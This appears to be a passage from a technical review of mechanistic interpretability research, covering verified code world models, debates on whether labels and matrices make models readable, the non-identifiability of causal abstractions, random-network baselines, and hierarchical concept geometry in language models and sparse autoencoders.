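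Programs have an advantage when predictions cover many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets 20 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A program with the correct rules makes no such errors. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for three small simulated worlds, such as one that tracks the backlog and bugs of a software team. The programs were exact on all 24 of the 20-step runs, while a language model that predicted each step directly completed none without error.

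The team accepted a program only if it ran properly and never broke declared conditions. This is a much weaker guarantee than "verified" suggests. A shop program that removes two items from stock for every one sold could satisfy the condition that stock never falls below zero. When a small language model wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, although none followed all the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that a program with slightly wrong rules would be a "confidently-wrong teacher".

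### Wentworth's argument about labels

The same problem affects every readable model, because the names in it may not match anything in the world. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates this with a causal graph in which the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the graph look easy to understand, but the model would make exactly the same calculations if every label were replaced with a random string. With different labels, the same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work.

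For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things outside it. On this view, researchers have to test whether a variable called "tree" tracks trees, just as they would test a neuron. Wentworth even suggests that neural networks may be the safer option, since nobody will assume they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

The leakage in the bird classifiers with concept bottlenecks supports this warning.

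One reply was that designers fix the meaning of symbols by choosing what each variable stands for and how the inputs set its value. For example, if engineers connect a variable called "temperature" to a thermometer, they have good reason to trust the name. The counterargument was that variables drift from their intended meanings even in programs written by people, which is a common source of bugs, and that the problem is much worse when a computer generates the program. The critics answered that this concedes their point, because correcting a programmer's mistake is easier than working out labels from scratch. Wentworth's side insisted on comparing systems that can do the same tasks, and people cannot write by hand a program that does what a large network does.

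The reply about designers seems right for thermometers and for small models that people write themselves. It does not help much with a learned world model, because most of the model's variables would have no designer.

A model's structure also helps make it readable. Even if the variables are named with random strings, the graph still shows that the first affects the last only through the variables between them. A reader can use this to predict what an intervention will do, and it would be much harder to learn from a network's weights. Wentworth's argument therefore shows that a label is not evidence of what a variable means, but it does not show that all models are equally hard to understand.

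Byrnes found Wentworth's post otherwise "true and important", but made a related criticism in a comment. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters where a network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret, but if it needs a trillion where the network needs a quadrillion, people can understand neither.

### The case for large matrices

1a3orn (2023) argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that people hoping for a much more readable alternative to neural networks will probably be disappointed, because general intelligence may require huge numbers of simple, connected units. Animals that became intelligent did so by acquiring more neurons. Programmers spent decades writing specialised software for vision, speech and translation, but neural networks overtook it within a few years.

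If intelligence needs such units, then matrices (the tables of numbers in a neural network) are the most readable kind known. Computers process them in fixed steps and can copy them exactly, whereas neurons in a brain fire at different times, and the strength of even one connection is hard to measure.

1a3orn also attributes most of the difficulty of understanding networks to the subject matter they learn. Any model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 must represent a great deal of the world, so it will be hard to understand whatever its form. This agrees with Byrnes's objection to Mayer, and PoE-World's use of thousands of lines for one game also supports it.

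Critics replied that computers also consist of vast numbers of simple units, transistors, yet people write readable programs for them. They added that if researchers can translate a network into a clear high-level description, someone could in principle have written that description directly. 1a3orn answered that a description can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, many networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, but methods that build decision trees from data might never find it.

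This answer is persuasive against methods that avoid neural networks, but less so against OPINE-World and DreamCoder, which use networks to search for programs and then store what they find as code. Both, however, work on problems far smaller than predicting human writing.

An interpretability researcher objected that networks are also hard to understand for reasons unrelated to their subject matter, such as superposition. 1a3orn conceded that the post had made interpretability sound too easy. Other commenters suggested keeping the matrices but dividing them into modules with narrow, deliberate connections between them. 1a3orn supported this but had doubts about how far developers could take it, because the parts of the brain most associated with intelligence seem to be the least specialised. Another commenter disputed this, saying the wiring of the human cortex is largely fixed before birth.

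## Can a causal explanation be found for any network at all?

Supporters of causal abstraction treat a good match between a simple causal model and a network as evidence of what the network computes. A match is evidence only if it could have failed, so a good match would explain nothing if researchers could fit almost any causal model to almost any network.

### An alignment map that does the computing

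Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is what happens when researchers place no limit on the alignment map, except that it must be reversible. Any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
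- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The team also proved that transformers almost always meet the second before training, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

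The equality task, with its variables X1 = [a = b] and X2 = [c = d], shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a network's internal state identifies the input, but the network has not computed X1 or X2. An alignment map could describe each state with two numbers, each encoding the whole input. The state for (1, 1, 2, 3) becomes (1123, 1123), and the state for (4, 5, 6, 6) becomes (4566, 4566). The left number represents X1 and the right number represents X2. The left number determines X1 because it records a and b.

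Copying X1 from (4, 5, 6, 6) into (1, 1, 2, 3) now gives (4566, 1123). No input produces this pair, so the designer can choose which internal state it stands for. The algorithm outputs true after the same swap, so the designer picks an unused state from which the network also outputs true. If the designer does this for every mismatched pair, the network matches the algorithm on every swap, even though all the comparing took place in the alignment map.

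With different choices of states, the same network would also match an algorithm that stores only the identity of a. The general proof works the same way. There are more real numbers than possible inputs, so each state can have its own code in every coordinate, and there are always enough unused states.

Translating a state into codes and straight back leaves it unchanged, so the map has no influence when nobody makes a swap. The network therefore still has to perform the task itself.

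### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but researchers might never find it by training on examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. An identity map assigns whole neurons to variables. A linear map can rotate the activations first, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). A nonlinear map is a neural network whose steps can all be undone.

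On the equality task, the identity map generally did worst. The linear map reproduced the original DAS results, with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) falling substantially by the third layer. The nonlinear map scored almost perfectly in every layer, so its scores no longer showed where the network held the variables. It also scored more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights. However, the algorithm that stores the identity of *a* stayed at about 50% with every map, apparently because even the nonlinear map was too small.

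The team then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, recording whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second. Of the four model sizes tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear map, IIA was perfect on untrained models of all four sizes.

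In the largest model, the most powerful map scored almost perfectly on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The powerful map's result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task. The map can score well on a model that has not learned the task because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can supply the answer.

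The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. If p, q and r are three equalities, then "(p and q) or (q and r)" always gives the same answer as "q and (p or r)", but the intermediate steps differ. The team used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first formula and another follow the second. With linear maps from the layer where training had placed the variables, the correct formula scored perfectly on each network, while the wrong formula scored about 0.75 on one and 0.65 on the other. With nonlinear maps, both formulas scored nearly perfectly on both networks.

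The theorem is a serious problem for unlimited maps, but it does not undermine results obtained with rotations. When researchers tested four causal models on Alpaca, for example, two fitted well and two did not. If rotations could fit anything, all four would have fitted well.

### Many explanations of one small network

Limiting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of the many ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for either of two cases, that only the left input is 1 or that only the right one is.

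The network was small enough for the team to test every circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. An interpretation of a circuit labels its neurons as logic gates in a way that is consistent with their activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

The team also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed for XOR. Both fitted with an IIA of 1, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

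As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope that large models will have fewer interpretations, because they have to do many things with the same weights. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

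The huge totals probably exaggerate the problem, since two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra neuron. The finding that two different algorithms both had perfect IIA is more worrying.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a simpler example to show how rival explanations can arise. Neurons A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because these two are equally simple. The candidates differ only when someone sets one neuron separately:

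| | Input 0 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result. Adding interventions can only rule out explanations, which is why IIA is stricter than testing whether a circuit works by itself. In a large network with backup pathways, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

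Pretrained language models also have alternative circuits for the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Some researchers reply that explanations only need to help people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. The reply seems good when competing explanations agree on everything people want to know. It is less reassuring about safety, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one.

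### Explanations of networks with random weights

In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to reflect the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without allowing for coincidences. If researchers test 1,000 places and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about 50 false alarms.

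*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for neural networks. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the check does not need many copies.

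Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain this information, because much of it comes with the words themselves and survives random processing. A high probe score may therefore reflect the input more than what the network has learned.

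Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a passage activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When the team replaced each word's encoding with fresh noise each time the word appeared, the score fell to about chance. The features of the random networks must therefore have reflected patterns in the text.

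Most features in random networks responded to only one word or a few, whereas features in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A feature for the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, but it does not show that the network has learned anything. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models. Other researchers found that SAEs recovered much more from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

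### Limits on the alignment map

The most direct response to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. But this assumes that networks store their variables in a way that rotations can separate, and some probably do not. For example, language models seem to represent the days of the week in a circle. A search limited to rotations may miss such a variable, while a more powerful search may find variables the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and suggest deciding case by case.

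Researchers could instead penalise complicated maps. As Pythia's training progressed, simpler nonlinear maps were enough for a perfect score, so it may help to compare how complex the map must be for a trained network and for a random one. Researchers who used probes had the same debate about complexity and never settled it.

Even linear maps can be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but isn't connected to anything later in the model. Suppose the neuron's activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Another direction, with a value of −1 for singular and 1 for plural, determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

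An alignment map could use the diagonal halfway between these two directions. "The man next to the counter" has the values (−2, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" has (2, −1). Copying the position along the diagonal from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 2 to both of his sentence's values, which gives (0, 1). The model then outputs "are", as though gender determined the verb.

The team found such "parasite features" in pretrained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. High IIA is therefore not enough to establish an explanation, even with a linear map. In the example, researchers could discover the mistake by changing only the gender neuron, which would not affect the verb, but in a real model it is harder to know which directions to separate.

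### Unseen inputs and stated assumptions

A good explanation should also work on inputs that researchers did not use to find it. In the main Pythia experiments, the same names could appear in both the training and test sentences for the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names in 2025, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still scored perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well.

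This is the best evidence that the trained model contains something the untrained one lacks. However, the inputs must be different enough, because nonlinear maps in the equality experiments still scored over 80% on random networks even with separate test data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they considered, how they measured error and how uncertain their results are. For instance, an IIA of 0.90 based on 100 independent swaps has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.96. A million swaps would make the interval tiny, but another explanation might still score just as well. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

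*Position* (2026) similarly asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims. Activation patching, for example, assumes that swapping activations does not switch on a normally dormant parallel pathway.

Other researchers are looking for conditions that guarantee a correct or unique answer. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that one algorithm finds a valid causal abstraction under a low-rank assumption, an assumption that suits systems where many small parts do similar jobs. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), if a task is hard enough and two networks make real use of their nonlinear functions, representations that match up to a linear map must also match neuron by neuron. No one has yet shown how often large trained models meet such conditions.

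### Whether two networks share an explanation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to the large one.

Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, its own variant should be closer only about half the time. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each network, and s counts how often the variant is closer:

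congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Congruity is 1 when the variant is closer half the time (s = n) and 0 when it is always closer (s = 2n).

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers they programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms they used sorted the numbers and two counted them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

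The hand-programmed networks make this test convincing because the right answers were known. But with the language models, the method relied on published circuits to decide which parts were safe to alter, so a mistaken circuit could distort the result. Congruity also cannot identify the shared algorithm.

### The view that networks contain explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think there is a definite explanation to find in a network that does well on new data. Such a network, they argue, must have captured some regularity in the world, and the internal structure that lets it do so is already an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation". They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer;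 matching outputs alone is not enough.

This is a reason to treat trained and random networks differently, since a random network has captured no regularity. The test with new names in Pythia fits this distinction well.

The view depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They say mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. They also argue that each network has only one ur-explanation. The XOR results do not refute this, because only one of the algorithms that fit may be the real one. But anyone who believes this still needs evidence to identify that algorithm. Checking whether an explanation's steps match the activations also requires an alignment map, which again raises the question of which maps to allow.

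Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on people's concepts and purposes, and that some networks may memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

### A test that could settle the matter

Repeating the experiment with the two formulas on large language models could settle much of this dispute. One team would train models to follow known algorithms and mix them with random models. A second team would declare which alignment maps it would allow, then search for explanations without knowing which models were which.

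A good fit would be evidence if the searchers consistently found the right algorithms, rejected others that give the same answers, and found nothing in the random models. But if incompatible algorithms kept fitting equally well on new kinds of input and under every intervention the searchers could devise, the critics would be right that a good fit does not show what a network computes.

A method that finds the algorithms researchers plant in networks might not work on ordinarily trained networks, whose algorithms may be messier. For these networks, the strongest result would be a proof that only one explanation can fit, under conditions that researchers can check in the network.

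## Do networks store knowledge in hierarchies?

A causal explanation with several levels is faithful only if the network has those levels too. For example, a network might infer that Tokyo is in Asia because Tokyo is in Japan and Japan is in Asia. It might instead have learned separately that Tokyo is in Japan and that Tokyo is in Asia, in which case an explanation that goes through Japan would be wrong.

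People who say that networks store knowledge in hierarchies can mean that the training data are hierarchical, that the network's representations reflect that hierarchy, or that its computation uses the hierarchy. Each claim needs its own evidence. DreamCoder's library is hierarchical by design, but nobody arranges the knowledge in an ordinary network into a hierarchy.

"Hierarchy" also covers two kinds of structure. In a taxonomy, specific categories belong to more general ones, as dogs belong to mammals. In a part-whole hierarchy, small parts make up larger ones, as words make up phrases. Simon's near-decomposable systems are part-whole hierarchies, so a network could represent a perfect taxonomy without itself dividing into nearly independent parts.

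### Hierarchy in the data

Linguists have long described sentences as trees. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested how well a tree-shaped model can predict text. Their "tree-gram" merges neighbouring tokens, then repeatedly merges the results. For a window of 32 tokens, its successive levels have 17, 9, 5, 3 and 2 nodes.

On a collection of synthetic short stories, tree-grams came close to the best possible predictions for windows of up to about eight tokens and beat shallow transformers of the same size. With longer windows they fell behind deep transformers, though Das and colleagues think better training methods might close the gap. Deep transformers did just as well on short windows without a built-in tree, so a tree is enough to predict short stretches of text but may not be necessary.

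### When depth helps

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by generating data from a hierarchy they have chosen. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) does this with the random hierarchy model. In this model, each class can be represented by several equivalent sequences of high-level features, called synonyms. Each of those features can in turn be represented by several synonymous sequences of lower-level features, and so on.

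In a small example with two levels, class 1 consists of AB and BA, and class 2 consists of AA and BB. A can be spelled xy or zz, and B can be spelled yx or xz. The inputs xyyx and zzyx both belong to class 1 because xy and zz are synonyms for A, so both inputs mean AB. A network that recognises synonyms can replace the four letters with two features, and then the two features with one class.

Suppose there are c classes, m synonyms for each feature and L levels, and each feature consists of s smaller ones. The input then has d = s^L symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more than L layers needed about

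c × m^L

training examples. In tests on two-level hierarchies, networks with one hidden layer needed a sizeable share of all possible inputs, whose number is

c × m^((d − 1)/(s − 1))

With eight classes, eight synonyms, features made of pairs and three levels, the first formula gives 4,096 and the second about 16.8 million.

The team also checked whether the deep networks had learned the synonyms, by measuring

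sensitivity = (average squared change in a layer when synonyms are swapped) / (average squared difference between two random inputs)

A value of 0 means that the layer does not distinguish between the synonyms. Sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms almost disappeared from the second layer onwards, and sensitivity to synonyms at the next level almost disappeared from the third layer onwards.

This is good evidence that the computation is hierarchical, not just the representations. In these networks each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so once a layer has lost the difference between two synonyms, no later layer can recover it. The same measurement would be weaker evidence in a transformer, because the residual stream carries earlier information forward.

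Depth does not help with every nested structure. Networks can discover synonyms because, within each class, synonyms occur equally often and other spellings occur at different rates. The tiny example lacks this clue because A and B are equally common in each position in both classes. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed these clues from larger hierarchies, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs. A network therefore learns nested structure efficiently only if the small parts on their own give some information about the answer.

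### The geometry of animals, mammals and dogs

Natural language has no such known rules, so researchers look for signs of hierarchy in a trained model's representations. A language model's last step scores every word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. A word's probability is proportional to e^score. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked how these word vectors should be arranged if the model represents a taxonomy.

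They start from a requirement about interventions. Adding the "animal" vector to the context should make animal words more likely, but should not favour mammals over birds. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The following vectors (the numbers are invented) meet the requirement:

animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), dog = (1, 1, 1)

The table shows how much the score of four words rises when someone adds each vector to the context.

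| Word | Word's vector | Adding "animal" | Adding "mammal" | Adding "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | (1, 1, −2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| sparrow | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the "animal" vector multiplies the odds of "dog" against "oak" by e (about 2.7) and leaves the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" unchanged. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, and the step from "mammal" to "dog" is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the "mammal" vector. Park and colleagues proved that when vectors meet their requirement, each category's vector is always its parent's vector plus a perpendicular step.

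They looked for this pattern in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a taxonomy. They first rescaled the word vectors to spread equally in every direction (whitening), then estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. Along that vector, the other 30% had values close to the prediction, while random words had values close to 0. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's was also nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

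As a further test, the team added the difference between "plant" and "animal" to the context. The score gap between animal and plant words grew by 5.1 on average, while the gap between reptile and mammal words changed by only 0.06. However, individual results varied considerably, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 for the mammal and reptile pairs. The test also covers only the model's last multiplication, so it does not show whether earlier layers use the taxonomy to compute their outputs.

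### Made-up categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that almost any set of categories would give the same pattern. They repeated the analysis with categories of random words, and again with word vectors from an untrained model. Both tests produced similar perpendicular vectors.

Their explanation starts from a vocabulary of six words, a to f, in a space with six dimensions. Whitening can make all six word vectors perpendicular, so the word a becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Now invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the category vectors are

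blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The step from "blegg" to "lant" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the "blegg" vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The two are therefore perpendicular, so the nonsense taxonomy has the geometry that the theory predicts for a real one.

Gemma's word vectors cannot all be perpendicular, because there are about 256,000 of them in only 2,048 dimensions. But with that many dimensions, even random vectors are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Golechha and colleagues also found that "joy" and "sadness" looked perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

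Park replied that the plot for joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. Estimating one gave a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added new ones, including a test with shuffled word vectors. Shuffling turns each category into a random collection of words but keeps each child category's words inside its parent category's list. The perpendicular pattern still appeared, as the blegg example would suggest.

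The team then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of the words, so that a child category's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors, roughly nine times the size expected from chance, but stayed close to 0 with the real ones. The critics were right about the original evidence, but this comparison is good evidence that the trained word vectors reflect a real taxonomy. The observation that categories form separate corners of a shape in the space is still not evidence of one, because nonsense categories do the same.

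### Word co-occurrence

The geometry may still have a simple origin. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. They measure this for words i and j with

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if the words were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words and about 0.67 for words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts.

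Words that are closer in WordNet have a higher M on average. In a small taxonomy of organisms, the fitted curve is

f(distance) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

"Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", which gives 0.17. "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart, which gives 0.01.

This is enough to produce a hierarchy. The four most specific words in the taxonomy are "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". The variance of their vectors is f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), or about 2.11, along the contrast between plants and animals, and f(0) − f(2), or about 1.80, along the contrast between birds and fish. The broad division therefore has the larger variance, and finer divisions follow in order. Nava and Wyart proved that this holds for regular binary trees of any depth if M is positive and falls with distance.

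They found the predicted order in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much older method that learns word vectors from nearby words. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the nearly perpendicular steps that Park and colleagues had reported.

Word2vec has no special mechanism for handling categories, so the geometry alone is not good evidence that a language model has one. The geometry is still real, and a language model could learn it from word statistics and then use it to reason. Nava and Wyart go further and write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". That seems too strong for language models, because the theory covers word2vec-style vectors, leaves out words with several meanings and does not describe how a transformer learns.

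### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

Evidence that a model uses a hierarchy has to come from inside the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Linear Hierarchical Encoding, which looks for taxonomies in the intermediate layers and also works for names with several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". The team studied two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

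For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", the method approximates how the model gets from its representation of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to that of "Japan" in a later one:

parent = W × child + b

It then runs this formula backwards to find the direction in the earlier layer that represents "part of Japan". The team tested whether these directions identify the right parent and whether they can change the model's answer. To move Paris from France to Germany, for example, they subtracted the "part of France" direction from the representation of Paris and added the "part of Germany" direction. The edit counted as a success if Germany became more probable than France. The test places were in Asia and Africa, while the formula had been fitted on places in other continents.

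| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: parent identified | Llama 3.2 3B: answer changed | Qwen3 14B: parent identified | Qwen3 14B: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

Two controls make these results more convincing. Shuffling the correct parents reduced accuracy to below 2%. In Llama 3.1 8B, changes of the same size in random directions succeeded in 0.14% of cases, compared with 56% for the directions the method found.

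The standard for success was fairly low, though, because a third answer could still rank above both France and Germany. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intended parent became the top answer in only 31% of cases, up from 1%. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method identified the right parent 80% of the time, but changing the direction it used changed the answer only 12% of the time. This shows that a model can represent information that has little effect on its answers.

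Sakata and colleagues then tested whether changing only a place's country would also change its region and continent. When they changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across all places given a country on another continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the model still gave the right region and continent in 85% of cases.

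The changes fit the taxonomy, but the continent changed without the country in at least 33% of cases, assuming that all three figures cover the same places. This should be rare if the model derived the continent from the country. More likely, the "part of Morocco" direction includes a general "African place" component, much as the "mammal" vector above includes the "animal" vector. The model could then derive the country and the continent separately from the same representation. Sakata and colleagues say that the results do not establish a step-by-step process.

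### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Overlap between general and specific concepts is also a problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the invented example above, the "animal" and "mammal" vectors have a cosine of 0.71. Park and colleagues point out that an SAE may have difficulty separating such vectors into animal, mammal and bird features. They suggest looking for the perpendicular steps instead.

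The penalty on active features makes the problem worse. Suppose a layer represents most animals as (1, 0) and dogs as (1, 1). An SAE with an "animal" feature along (1, 0) and a "dog" feature along (0, 1) needs both features to describe a dog, for a total activation of 2. If the "dog" feature points along the diagonal instead, that feature alone can describe a dog, with an activation of 1.41. Training therefore favours a "dog" feature that includes "animal", and an "animal" feature that is active for every animal except dogs.

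This is called feature absorption, and it is easy to miss because every passage that activates the "animal" feature is about animals. Feature splitting has a similar cause, since an SAE with separate poodle and terrier features needs only one active feature to describe each breed.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are a proposed remedy. They arrange their features in a fixed order and have to rebuild the activations several times, using only the first few features, then a longer list, and finally all of them. With two lists, training minimises

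‖h − ĥ_short‖² + ‖h − ĥ_full‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

Suppose the short list in the example contains only "animal". If absorption has switched this feature off for dogs, the short list's error on a dog is 1² + 1² = 2 and the total is 2 + 1.41λ. If the feature stays on, the error is 1 and the total is 1 + 2λ, which is lower whenever λ is below about 1.7. The early features therefore tend to stay general, and the later ones add detail.

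With the extra condition, a Matryoshka SAE's full list of features usually rebuilds the activations less exactly than an ordinary SAE of the same size. The condition also makes the result weaker evidence of hierarchy, since the SAE arranges its features from general to specific partly because its training rewards this. Researchers still have to change those features in the original network and see whether the network's behaviour follows the same arrangement.

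### Fillers and roles

A taxonomy cannot represent the difference between "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". For that, a network has to record which word plays which part. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks do this by combining a "filler", such as "actor", with a "role", such as "subject". The representation is the sum of these combinations:

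h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's.

Suppose a network has to store the sequence 2, 7, with the digits as fillers, and that the role of first place is (1, 1) and the role of second place is (1, −1). The sequence becomes 2 × (1, 1) + 7 × (1, −1) = (9, −5), while 7, 2 becomes (9, 5). Adding the digits alone would give 9 for both sequences. The network recovers the first digit from (9, −5) by adding the two numbers and halving the result, which gives (9 − 5)/2 = 2. It recovers the second by subtracting the second number from the first and halving the result, which gives (9 + 5)/2 = 7.

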